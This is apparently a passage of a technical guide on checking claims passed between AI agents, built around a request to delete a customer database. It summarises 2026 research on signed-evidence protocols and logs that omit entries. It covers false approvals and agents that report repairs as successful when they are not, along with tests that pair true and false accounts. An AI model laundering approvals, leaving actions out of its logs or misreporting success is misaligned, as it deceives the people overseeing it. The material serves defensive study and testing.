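PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh set before the first run. It was supposed to accept no lies and prove at least 99% of honest claims, but it proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. In the two unproven honest claims, the agent had reached a web server, but the server returned a "page not found" error and the executor recorded a failure. PCM met the other two targets. It left unproven all 72 claims that rested on an agent's own report, and two separately written checking programs agreed on every message.

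These results come from the protocol's designer, Ghosh, who also chose the kinds of lie. In an earlier run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh fixed the faults this exposed before running a slightly larger version of the same test, so the final score partly reflects fixes made for these cases. The comparison with deployed protocols uses models built from their specifications, not the actual software.

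#### Genuine records behind false claims

Several gaps emerged while Ghosh was developing PCM. One was self-reported success, in which an agent can run a test itself and write in the result that the independent executor ran it. PCM therefore ignores what the agent writes about the source and reads a field that only the signer can set.

Agents also choose the names of their calls. An agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then cite the approval of "refund-81-approved". An early draft of PCM accepted this. PCM now requires the approval, the request it answered, and the record of the call behind that request. An agent could still present an approval for a $5 refund with a request for $50, so Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request. For the database, the deployment agent should likewise check which tool and inputs the owner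 approved, rather than rely on the job's name.

An honest executor can also record a misleading success. Some commands run a test suite and report success even if the tests fail. PCM rejects such commands, but an agent can still run a real test command that selects no tests. A badly written backup script could report success in the same way, and a trial restore would expose it.

Ghosh recommends that the receiver guard against out-of-date evidence by rejecting records older than a set limit or older than the last known change. A receiver that has the file can also compare its contents with the claim. None of these checks would reveal that the owner withdrew an approval ten minutes ago. PCM's signed permissions expire within 24 hours, but nobody can revoke them before then.

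PCM also requires trust in the signer, and anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records. Similarly, *CATP* (2026), another system of signed receipts for agents' actions, records the policy in force when the system made a decision, but its receipts cannot independently prove that the host computer was trustworthy or carried out the steps in the recorded order.

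### Logs with missing entries

A valid signature on a log shows that nobody without the key has changed the signed entries, but the log may still leave out things that happened. In the email case that Zhao constructed, the agent's log is signed, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the log passes its checks. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account.

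The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it did not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the verdict on that email open until another record shows who sent it. The gateway's log can reveal the gap because every external email passes through the gateway and the agent does not write that log.

Zhao sets three conditions for accepting a claim that every action followed a policy:

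- **Coverage:** there is evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as a complete record that the agent does not write.
- **Authorisation:** if the policy requires approval of each action's details, independent records show that a person approved them, such as the recipient and the attachment.
- **Completeness:** someone has checked for missing entries separately from checking the signatures.

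The argument for the first condition compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". An independent gateway record would distinguish the two histories. The proof assumes that the gateway's record is accurate and that the agent cannot alter it. Zhao has not tested the method on real logs.

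*Hearsay* (2026) comes closer to a practical test. It adds a recorder outside the harness, the software that connects an agent's model to its tools. The recorder keeps every request to the model and every reply, and the researchers compare this ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record was fabricated or rewritten. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside ledger exposed all 28. But most of what examiners cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and proof that the agent wrote them does not make them true.

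The deployment agent can compare the database's access log with the network's connection records in the same way. A connection that appears only in the network records suggests that the access log is incomplete. One that appears only in the access log may have come from a program on the same machine as the database, or someone may have invented the entry.

### Delivery, authorisation and execution

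Even complete and accurate records don't settle who may approve an action. Zhu and colleagues draw separate maps for passing on a message, authorising an action and carrying it out. The first shows which agents can send messages to which others, the second shows which groups of signers can authorise an action, and the third shows which agents can request it from a tool and whether the tool checks the approval before acting.

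From the second map they calculate the "authority cut", the smallest number of compromised signers that could produce a valid approval for a false claim:

$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

Here $x$ is the action, $\mathcal{Q}_x$ contains every group of signers whose joint signatures authorise it, and $|Q|$ is the size of a group. The cut is 1 if one signature is enough, and 2 if any two of three signers can authorise the action.

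Suppose each signer has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. A false claim then has a 5% chance of getting a valid approval if one signature is enough, but only about a 0.7% chance if two of three are needed. If one server holds all three keys, a single break-in may be enough to approve a false claim. The calculation also assumes that honest signers never sign a false claim, so the two-signature rule gives no protection when two signers rely on the same faulty dashboard.

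#### What changed the agents' decisions

When Zhu and colleagues sent the same final message by different routes, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect on how often agents acted on false claims. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results varied by model. Under one approval policy, false claims led to completed actions 33 percentage points less often on one route than on another with GPT-5.4, but 7 points more often with Llama 4 Maverick. Because the wording changed along with the route, these results cannot separate the effects of the two.

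Authenticated delegation increased action on true and false claims about equally. In a later experiment, a verified identity stopped Nemotron from acting on false claims, but also reduced its action on true claims from 57% to zero. Extra metadata that gave no authority raised Nemotron's rate of action to 83% for both true and false claims.

Requiring more signatures could also stop useful work. Under a two-of-three rule with two compromised signers, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action for only 3.3% of false claims, but under the same rule it chose it for 0.8% of true ones.

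#### A tool that refuses invalid approvals

The researchers also gave four models 48 tasks in which some approvals were invalid, and the tool checked each approval before acting. The table shows the results for false claims with invalid approvals.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
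| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column has zeros because the tool is designed to reject every invalid approval. This matters in practice, since two of the models would otherwise have taken the wrong action in about half of these cases. After each of 257 refusals, the agents received the facts, and they chose a safe step every time. This shows how they act when given the facts, but not that they would have looked for them.

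The tool still accepts a valid approval from compromised signers. In a separate experiment with Llama, it acted on every false claim that had such an approval.

These tasks were synthetic, so the percentages do not show how often real systems fail this way. Four models took part in the routing and tool experiments, two in the signer experiments, and only Llama in the last experiment. Claude and Nemotron had failed that experiment's screening test, which Zhu and colleagues say excluded some valid but cautious answers. An attempt to test delivery, authorisation and execution together failed its quality checks.

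The database deletion tool should itself require an approval that names cust-old-1. If the operations agent persuades the deployment agent to delete without one, the deletion will fail. The owner should also be able to sign the approval from an account that neither agent can use.

### A valid signature on a false statement

In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between two software packages. The publisher of one package falsely claims in its description that the other is no longer being developed and that this package has replaced it. The publisher is genuine, and the description contains no instructions to the agent.

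Across 72 such choices, the agent picked the dishonest publisher's package every time without a signature and 69 times with a valid one. In 36 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who had published the package, but that is not evidence about the state of the competitor's package. Across thirteen other models, the attack worked in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to nearly 100%.

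When Louck and colleagues labelled each description as the publisher's own statement, the attack still worked in all 72 cases. When they also warned the agent that the descriptions were unverified, it worked in 51.

One proposal is to check "standing", meaning whether the speaker is entitled to make claims about the subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to declare a competitor's package abandoned. The package registry records who owns each package, so a program can check standing without determining whether the claim is true. Removing sentences that failed the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. But the check lets through any false claim that a publisher makes about its own package.

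For the deletion request, standing helps to decide where to look. The operations agent can speak for its own work, but not for the owner or the invoicing service, so the claims about approval and readers need other sources. If the operations agent ran the backup, it has standing to report the result, but it may still be wrong. Accepting claims only from agents with standing would also discard useful warnings. For example, the monitoring agent does not own the invoicing service, but it may have seen that service connect to the database this morning.

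### What direct checks cost

PCM's checks take about a millisecond per message, and the sender waits about a second for its evidence. For the database, most of the delay comes from the trial restore, which may take hours, and from waiting for the owner. That delay is usually worthwhile when a mistake would cost $20,000, and a $50 check then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a wrong deletion by more than 0.25 percentage points.

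Some records no longer exist. If the access log covers only the past week, no query will recover the other 93 days. The deployment agent can search the company's scheduled jobs and code for the database's address, but that search would miss a script on someone's laptop. The agent should tell the owner what is missing so the owner can decide whether to wait for a longer log.

A service could also reconnect between the check and the deletion. With the owner's permission, the agent can avoid most of this risk by first blocking new connections and ending existing ones. It then makes a final backup, restores it to the spare server, compares the copies, and deletes the live database. The data can't change after the backup, and a service that still needs the database will fail before the data is deleted.

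A compromised source is harder to deal with, because its records may look normal. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the user keeps a signed hash of the existing records, which makes later changes detectable. This doesn't help if the records were false from the start. If the deployment agent suspects the backup service, it can rely less on the job record and more on comparing the restored data with the live database. If it suspects the access log, it needs a record written by a different system.

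### When a peer is the best evidence

Asking a peer is still the best way to learn about readers that no record shows, such as the finance team's manual export, and about systems that the deployment agent cannot open. If the operations agent controls the access log, the monitoring agent's own traffic capture may be the only independent record.

If no suitable record or peer is available, the deployment agent should leave the database in place. It can still take reversible steps that its existing permissions allow, such as turning on fuller access logging or preparing the deletion without running it. It can also make another backup if the company's privacy rules allow another copy of the customer data. It still needs the owner's permission to disconnect the database.

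An urgent request still needs approval, though it may call for a different action. If the operations agent says storage will run out tonight and nobody can reach the owner, the deployment agent can add temporary storage, provided its permissions cover the expense. That deals with the reported emergency whether or not the rest of the account is true.

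## Testing the procedure with true and false accounts

Suppose the deployment agent uses the checking procedure for a month and carries out forty deletions without a problem. If every account that month was true, the designers still can't tell how the procedure handles a false one. They therefore need to write false accounts themselves and test the procedure with them on a copy of the company's systems, where a wrong deletion does no harm.

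### Building pairs of cases

Each test case has two versions with an identically worded request and one hidden difference. Zhu and colleagues built their paired cases this way. For example, last night's backup might have covered cust-old-1 in the true version but the test copy in the false one. Other pairs can differ in whether a service still connects, or whether an approval covered only the test copy. If only one fact changes at a time, a failure shows which claim the procedure did not check.

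Some pairs should involve an approval that the owner later withdrew, because an agent's memory may still return it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both records and ranked the revoked one higher, though one did so only under a non-default setting. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

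The designers should decide which version is true when they build the case. Ghosh labelled each test message from what had happened, never from a checking program's verdict, and used a third label, "unknowable", for messages backed only by the sender's own report. The designers should also count separately the cases that no available record can settle. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), trading agents made 70 false claims about product transfers, and the inventory records clearly contradicted only 4 of them. When no record can settle a case, the correct result is to leave the database in place.

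The score should be based on the state of the systems, not on the agents' reports. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a database repair task and an altered version of it in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second. Agents repaired the ordinary version and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. In 17 runs of the altered version, they wrongly reported success 11 times. Each time, they had checked the repair with a test write, which worked just before the fault returned.

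### Why the agent must be able to seek more evidence

If the deployment agent sees only the request, the two versions of a case are identical to it. Writing $m$ for the message,

$$P(\text{act} \mid m, \text{true account}) = P(\text{act} \mid m, \text{false account})$$

Any difference between the results for true and false accounts is due to chance. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues that used unsigned claims, Llama 4 Maverick chose the protected action in 98.3% of false cases and 95.0% of true ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 never chose it. These figures measure only how willing each model was to act on a message.

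The test must therefore include evidence that changes with the hidden fact, such as a job history, peers that can query it, and a simulated owner who answers questions, but it should not tell the agent where to look. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Whether an agent contacted a peer depended largely on whether the task mentioned the documents the peer held. The paper found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test a peer's factual claim. If a test prompt mentions that the monitoring agent can see backup jobs, a good result may come from the hint. The deployment agent should have only the instructions it will have in real use.

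### Two rates, read together

The false-account action rate is the share of false-account cases in which the deployment agent acts, and the true-account completion rate is the same share for true-account cases. An agent that refuses every request has a perfect false-account action rate of 0%, but it is useless because its true-account completion rate is also 0%.

The figures in the next table are invented and reuse the probabilities from the backup example. In the shared channel, the second and third peers repeat the first peer's answer. The agent acts only if everyone it asks confirms. The last column assumes that 5% of accounts are false, that a correct deletion gains $400 and a wrong one loses $20,000, and that checking is free.

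| Arrangement | False-account action rate | True-account completion rate | Average value per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| No check | 100% | 100% | −$620 |
| One peer | 20% | 90% | $142 |
| Three peers in a shared channel | 20% | 90% | $142 |
| Three peers asked separately | 0.8% | 72.9% | $269 |
| Query to the source of record | 1% | 99% | $366 |

With $s$ for the share of false accounts, $A$ for the false-account action rate, $C$ for the true-account completion rate, and $G$ and $L$ for the gain and loss, the value is

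$$(1-s)\,C\,G - s\,A\,L$$

Half of the test cases are false by design, but the share in real use may be much lower, and the best arrangement can depend on that share. If only one account in a thousand is false, the query is still best, at about $395 per request. Acting without a check is worth about $380, more than the roughly $291 from asking three peers separately, because the peers block more than a quarter of the legitimate deletions.

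Real checkers also look better when judged on one rate instead of both. In *TeamBench* (2026), agents whose job was to verify a team's work rejected 6.6% of valid work but accepted 49.4% of the work that failed. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a stricter verifier for retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 invalid results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%).

### Running the comparison

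No 2026 study appears to compare all five arrangements, from no check to a query, on the same cases, so the design here is a proposal. Each arrangement gets the same pairs, the same deployment agent and a fresh copy of the systems, so that nothing an agent learned in one run carries over to the next.

The comparison needs another control, because a peer may help simply by attempting the problem a second time. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave data-analysis agents tool results that a program had silently altered. They compared a second run that had not seen the first answer with one that received the first answer and an instruction to check it. When the program altered only the first result, the run that had not seen the first answer already did well. The designers can add a similar run in which a new instance of the deployment agent handles the request with the same tools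 and no peers.

The designers can also query the source of record in the background during every run, without showing anyone the result. For each wrong deletion, they would then know whether a query would have prevented it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, with a language model and an ordinary program judging the same message and decision.

Three conditions should vary in the arrangements with peers:

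- **What the peers have read.** Some have not seen the false message, and others have. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) separates a third condition, in which an agent reads the same content without learning that it came from others.
- **Which models they run on.** The peers are either copies of the deployment agent's model or a mixture from several developers.
- **How many have instructions to support the account.** *Believed but Not Said* (2026) uses groups of ten agents in which none, one or three push a false claim. It also asks each agent privately what it thinks, which separates a peer that believes the claim from one that only goes along with it.

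Two levels of exposure, two mixtures of models and three numbers of colluding peers make 12 combinations. Testing 60 pairs of true and false accounts in every combination takes 1,440 runs for each arrangement of three peers. Varying one condition at a time takes fewer runs but could miss a combination in which the procedure fails. For example, sharing a model might do little harm unless the peers have also read the false message.

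The designers should log whether each peer read the message. In the main experiment by Tao and Yin, the altered result reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of runs, depending on the software framework. The remaining runs cannot show whether the agent resists a false result. The designers should also decide beforehand how to count missing answers. In *TeamBench*, the verifier gave no verdict in 942 of 2,025 runs, and counting these as failures changed the error rate. For a deletion, a missing answer should count as no confirmation.

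#### The closest existing comparison

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested part of this design with short factual claims instead of accounts of a task. Three small models judged whether each claim was true, first from the claim alone and then with a trusted reference text. Each false claim was a true one with a number or a name changed.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False accepted (numbers) | True accepted (numbers) | False accepted (names) | True accepted (names) |
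|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, claim alone | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| All three, claim alone | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Majority, with reference | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For changed numbers, requiring all three models to agree halved both the false-acceptance rate and the true-acceptance rate. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance stayed at about 1.4, so the panel accepted fewer accounts, but its acceptances were no more informative. For changed names, requiring unanimity raised the ratio from about 5 to 11.

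The perfect scores with references are a best case, since each reference directly contradicted the altered claim. Zhou and Lin used a basic search program to find reference sentences for the scientific claims that the majority had accepted. The false-acceptance rate fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but the true-acceptance rate also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%. The query arrangement should therefore use the company's real records, including the access log that covers only seven days.

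A rule that tries to count independent sources can admit a larger share of false claims than of true ones. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for admitting claims to a memory shared by six agents. One rule merged near-identical reports and then required two separate sources. With Claude Opus 5 agents, it admitted 25.0% of false claims and 10.8% of true ones, and it also favoured false claims with the other three models. Such a rule rejects a true claim that has only one source, but can admit a false claim that appears in two different wordings. A test using only false claims would not have shown that the rule admitted true claims less often. The scenarios were fictional and included many deliberate copies, so the rates would differ elsewhere.

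Peers without access to the facts may also lower both rates. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), adding observers with no first-hand evidence made groups less likely to agree on a false answer, but the groups became uncertain rather than agreeing on the right one.

### How many cases are enough

If the true false-account action rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

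$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 trials without a failure, $p_{\max}$ is about 4.9%. At that rate, a company that received 1,000 deletion requests, 50 of them with false accounts, could still lose two or three databases. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to about 7.7%.

The completion rate is uncertain too. If the agent acts on 54 of 60 true accounts, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 95%.

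These calculations require independent trials, and repeated runs of one case are not independent. Suppose the designers run six false accounts ten times each and see no failures. If each case always turns out the same way, they have only six trials, and the limit is about 39%. If runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of voters gives about 11 trials and a limit of about 24%. Zhu and colleagues handled this by treating each task, with all its runs, as one unit in their statistics. Sixty requests that differ only in the database name have much the same problem, because they all test one way for an account to be false.

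Using the same cases for every arrangement makes comparisons more precise. Suppose asking one peer leads to wrong deletions in 12 of 60 false cases, asking three separate peers leads to wrong deletions in 5, and 4 of those cases are the same. The arrangements then differ on nine cases, and the three peers did better on eight of them. If the arrangements were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

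### Signs that the procedure is failing

When peers' answers repeat the request's wording, a small error planted in the request can reveal that they relied on it. If the request gives 02:10 as the backup's end time and the service shows 01:52, a peer that answers "02:10" did not get the time from the service. Similar wording alone does not prove that peers share a source, as Bara showed.

**Peers agree unanimously but state no evidence.** In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, the lead agent accepted website text that a peer had quoted and filed its result with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". Agreement is not enough even when peers give different explanations. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that such explanations can rest on the same unverified connection. In that paper, agents that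 read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the final decision came from a majority vote or from a judge that could read the original material. The test should therefore record which evidence each peer used.

**Checks that never change a decision.** In the simulated trading study, agents made 137 false claims about payments. In every case the agent had read the payment ledger earlier, and in 73% of cases it had read it within the previous simulated day. Tao and Yin count the runs in which an agent makes a fresh check and still adopts the false answer. For the deletion test, the designers can compare each decision with the one made without a check. If the two match on every false account, the peers' checks have only added delay.

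If one account in a hundred is false, even a perfect check should stop only about one request in a hundred in ordinary use, so a month without a stopped request may not show whether the check works. The company can learn more by occasionally sending an account it knows is false to a test copy of the database.

The designers also need to repeat the test when the models, the instructions or the kinds of false account change. Zhou and Lin calibrated their panel on claims that contradicted themselves. The panel wrongly accepted about 1% of these, so it seemed safe to use without references. When the false claims had changed numbers instead, the same panel accepted 42.9% of them.
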